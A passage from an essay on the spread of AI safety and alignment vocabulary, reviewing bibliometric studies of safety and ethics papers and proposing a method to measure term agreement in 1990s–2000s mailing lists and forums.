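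That is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need better information. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes is also too short a time to learn a vocabulary. A better test would teach one group the arguments in technical terms and another the same arguments in plain words, then question both again some months later.

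Field based the nine statements on interviews about AI risk that Vael Gates held with around 100 AI researchers in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred texts written for them, usually by other machine learning researchers, which were more technical and less philosophical. Field's respondents likewise rated the excerpt from Russell, a textbook author, most favourably. If this preference is general, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was much better suited to spreading terms among these researchers than *Superintelligence* or a LessWrong post.

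### The spread of "alignment" in print

For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers on the subject up to November 2023. The search returned 734 papers. After screening these and following up references, they had 172 papers and analysed 85 of them in full.

A search for papers on "value alignment" found that publishing began "in earnest around 2015" and generally increased afterwards. Russell had begun to promote the term in November 2014, so the result partly reflects the age of the phrase. The papers often cited an earlier book by Wallach and Allen on building human values into machines, which belongs to the older field of machine ethics. Some of this literature therefore draws on work from outside the mailing lists and forums.

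McKinlay and colleagues found that definitions of value alignment varied and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. Some authors meant matching a machine's objective function to a person's, while others stated only a broad goal. One group used the term to mean choosing between social norms. The sample may understate the problem, because at the full-text stage the reviewers kept only papers that tried to define the term.

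A few of the early communities' terms appear in the review, somewhat altered. McKinlay and colleagues list "corrigibility" among the risks that worry researchers, presumably meaning the lack of it, since MIRI used the word for a property that designers want. They also credit Yudkowsky with "unforeseen instantiation", for people's inability to anticipate every situation an AI may meet. The term is easy to confuse with Bostrom's "perverse instantiation".

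The meaning of "alignment" is looser still among researchers in natural language processing. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for keywords such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". They removed irrelevant topics automatically, then had three people read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers. This left 281 papers on whether the behaviour of text-based systems is socially desirable.

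The readers labelled each paper by the behaviour it aimed to bring about. They most often chose "underspecified", for abstracts that did not clearly state one. Many of the other papers were about safety, and fewer dealt with culture, bias or humour. The "underspecified" label probably exaggerates the vagueness a little, because a full paper may explain what its abstract leaves out. But Dönmez and Falenska also read many papers closely and found that authors often treated values, morals and users' preferences as interchangeable. So a more "aligned" model could be one that refuses to help build a bomb or one that writes at the length its users like.

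### How many papers are about AI safety?

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their main subject. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking papers on AI ethics.

Research on agent foundations, the theory MIRI had put at the centre of its 2014 agenda, did not share in this growth. It fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, although the number of papers went from about six in the first year to about eight in the last. The theorists had not stopped publishing at these conferences, but a much larger group had joined them, and most of the newcomers had little need for the theorists' terms.

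The totals depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva's category covers work on making highly capable systems safe from dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, while research on making narrower models reliable has a separate category. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a much broader definition. They searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", then added papers by following references from 11 influential works. The resulting 383 papers were mostly peer-reviewed and showed increasing growth since 2016.

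Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as systems that perform badly because some of their training data is wrongly labelled. Much of this would count as reliability under Silva's definitions. Their smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, includes work on corrigibility. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research naturally extends older engineering practice. They make a good case, but it doesn't show that the researchers they reviewed had adopted the community's vocabulary, because a paper on "robust" classification could match the search without containing the phrase "AI safety".

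Definitions also affect Silva's finding that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. The language model had to give each paper one main subject, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics, whatever its author called it. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in terms of safety. This finding is more telling because it depends on the authors' own language.

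### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics is the outside field closest to AI safety, so one might expect safety terms to reach its researchers early. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for links between the two groups at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. The safety keywords include "corrigibility", "oracle AI" and "tool AI", all familiar from MIRI, Bostrom or the argument with GiveWell.

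This left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. So more than nine in ten papers used words from just one of the lists. This is partly because Roytburg and Miller drew the words from surveys of each field. Counting the papers that use each word in the same data would measure more directly how far "corrigibility" has spread.

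Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Of the collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5% stayed within safety, and of those involving ethics researchers, 68.2% stayed within ethics. The overall figure is higher because each collaboration between the two fields is counted in both groups' figures but only once in the total.

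The calculation works only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to one field. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people who collaborate a great deal and would exist without any divide. A modest gap in how many pairs were closely connected is better evidence for a divide. A chain of at most five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics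 pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

Researchers can read each other's work without co-authoring papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from their earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

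Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By this measure, 95.4% were "disengaged". They describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields. That is too strong for many of these papers, because someone writing about noisy training data, for example, has no obvious reason to discuss injustice.

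"Value alignment" was a common topic among the few papers that did engage. About a third of them dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share with teaching machines what people want. Among the papers that did not engage, each share was about a tenth. Some authors used a safety technique to give a system particular values, while others doubted that anyone could combine the values of people who disagree into a single target. They understood the term similarly enough to debate it, as Goertzel and Yudkowsky had done with "Friendliness".

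An appendix to the study includes a comparison by year. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the similarity of two vectors, **a** and **b**, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Over the years, safety papers became more similar to the average ethics paper, but ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper in the same way. If this reflects vocabulary, the influence ran from ethics to safety.

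The similarity between safety and ethics papers may not reflect shared vocabulary, because the measure also picks up subject and style. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific papers sound alike. A change of subject could also explain the similarity. Much safety research once dealt with simulated agents learning by trial and error. A paper about a chatbot that gives people advice will resemble an ethics paper about chatbots, even if its author has never read one.

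Some researchers now use "Safe & Ethical AI" as a name for the whole area. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) uses it in a questionnaire about how often researchers collaborate with people in different parts of the area. The questionnaire still lists "AI safety/alignment" under technical research, alongside model training, and "empirical AI ethics/fairness" under sociotechnical research, alongside psychology.

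### Comparing the surveys and the counts

The number of safety papers is a poor guide to how many people know the vocabulary of the 2000s and early 2010s, because a researcher can study how users trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers without any theory of what very different agents would all want. The rapid growth in safety papers is therefore compatible with Field's finding that most experts barely knew instrumental convergence. The survey and the counts are more consistent for "alignment", which many researchers recognise and use, though the reviews of papers show that they often mean different things by it.

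The studies of the safety–ethics divide are also compatible, because two groups can write increasingly similar papers while their members seldom work together or cite each other.

None of these studies can test what Burden and colleagues wrote about the period before 2014. The table shows what the counts cover.

| Study | Source of papers | Period | Papers on safety or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
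| McKinlay and colleagues | Scopus and bibliographies | Up to November 2023 | 172 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, first study | Two databases and cited works | Up to November 2023 | 383 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, second study | First study, laboratories and individuals | Up to July 2025 | 1,780 |
| Dönmez and Falenska | ACL Anthology | 2022–2025 | 281 |
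| Silva | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |

Three of the six studies cover only work from 2020 or later. The other three can include older papers, but they draw on academic databases and laboratories' publications and leave out the mailing lists and forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh name the absence of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a limitation of their first study. Kirchner and others included forum posts in an early map of alignment research in 2022, but a study of the 2000s would also need the mailing lists.

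### How to measure the 2000s

The surviving archives are large enough for a proper study. The Extropians list and its successor alone left about 256,000 messages, and SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong would extend the record to 2014. Researchers would first have to remove quoted text from earlier messages, correct impossible dates, and find early copies of blog posts that were later edited. They could include the semi-confidential Singularitarians list in the totals, but should think carefully before quoting it.

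The study should look for ideas first, because a search for today's terms would miss names that didn't catch on. Most messages were not about AI, so the researchers could use a broad search to find those that might be, then take a random sample from each year. Readers would mark every passage about, say, a very fast jump to superintelligence, and record what its author called it. This would group "hard takeoff", "foom" and Yudkowsky's forgotten "very-rapid-transcendence" together, along with any names nobody has thought to look for.

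A simple measure of agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen authors use the same name for an idea. If a share *p*₁ of authors use the first name, *p*₂ the second, and so on, that chance is roughly

*H* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

If four names are equally popular, *H* is 0.25. If 85% of authors use one name and 5% use each of the other three, *H* is about 0.73. A rise in *H* between 1996 and 2014 would show that people were settling on one word for one idea. Counting each author once a year would keep Yudkowsky's very large output from dominating the result.

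The same formula works in reverse for definitions. Readers could record which of the competing senses of "friendly" the writer meant in each use. If *H* rose for names but not for meanings, people had adopted the same word without agreeing on what it meant, as seems to have happened since in alignment papers.

The researchers could test whether the communities caused the change by following newcomers. If people arrived with their own words and switched to the usual ones within a few months, they probably learned them from the list or forum. If they already used the standard terms in their first message, as Andrew Lias did with "SI" in 2000, they had learned them elsewhere or by reading without posting. A sudden rise in agreement after the publication of *Superintelligence* would suggest that the book caused it. The researchers should also measure *H* in ordinary AI conference papers from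 the same years, in case scientific vocabulary was becoming more uniform everywhere.

A language model could do much of the reading, as it did for Silva, but people would have to check a good sample of its decisions. The model would have been trained on later texts, including *Superintelligence*, so it might read Bostrom's distinctions into a message from 1998, as Muehlhauser did with a novel from 1977.
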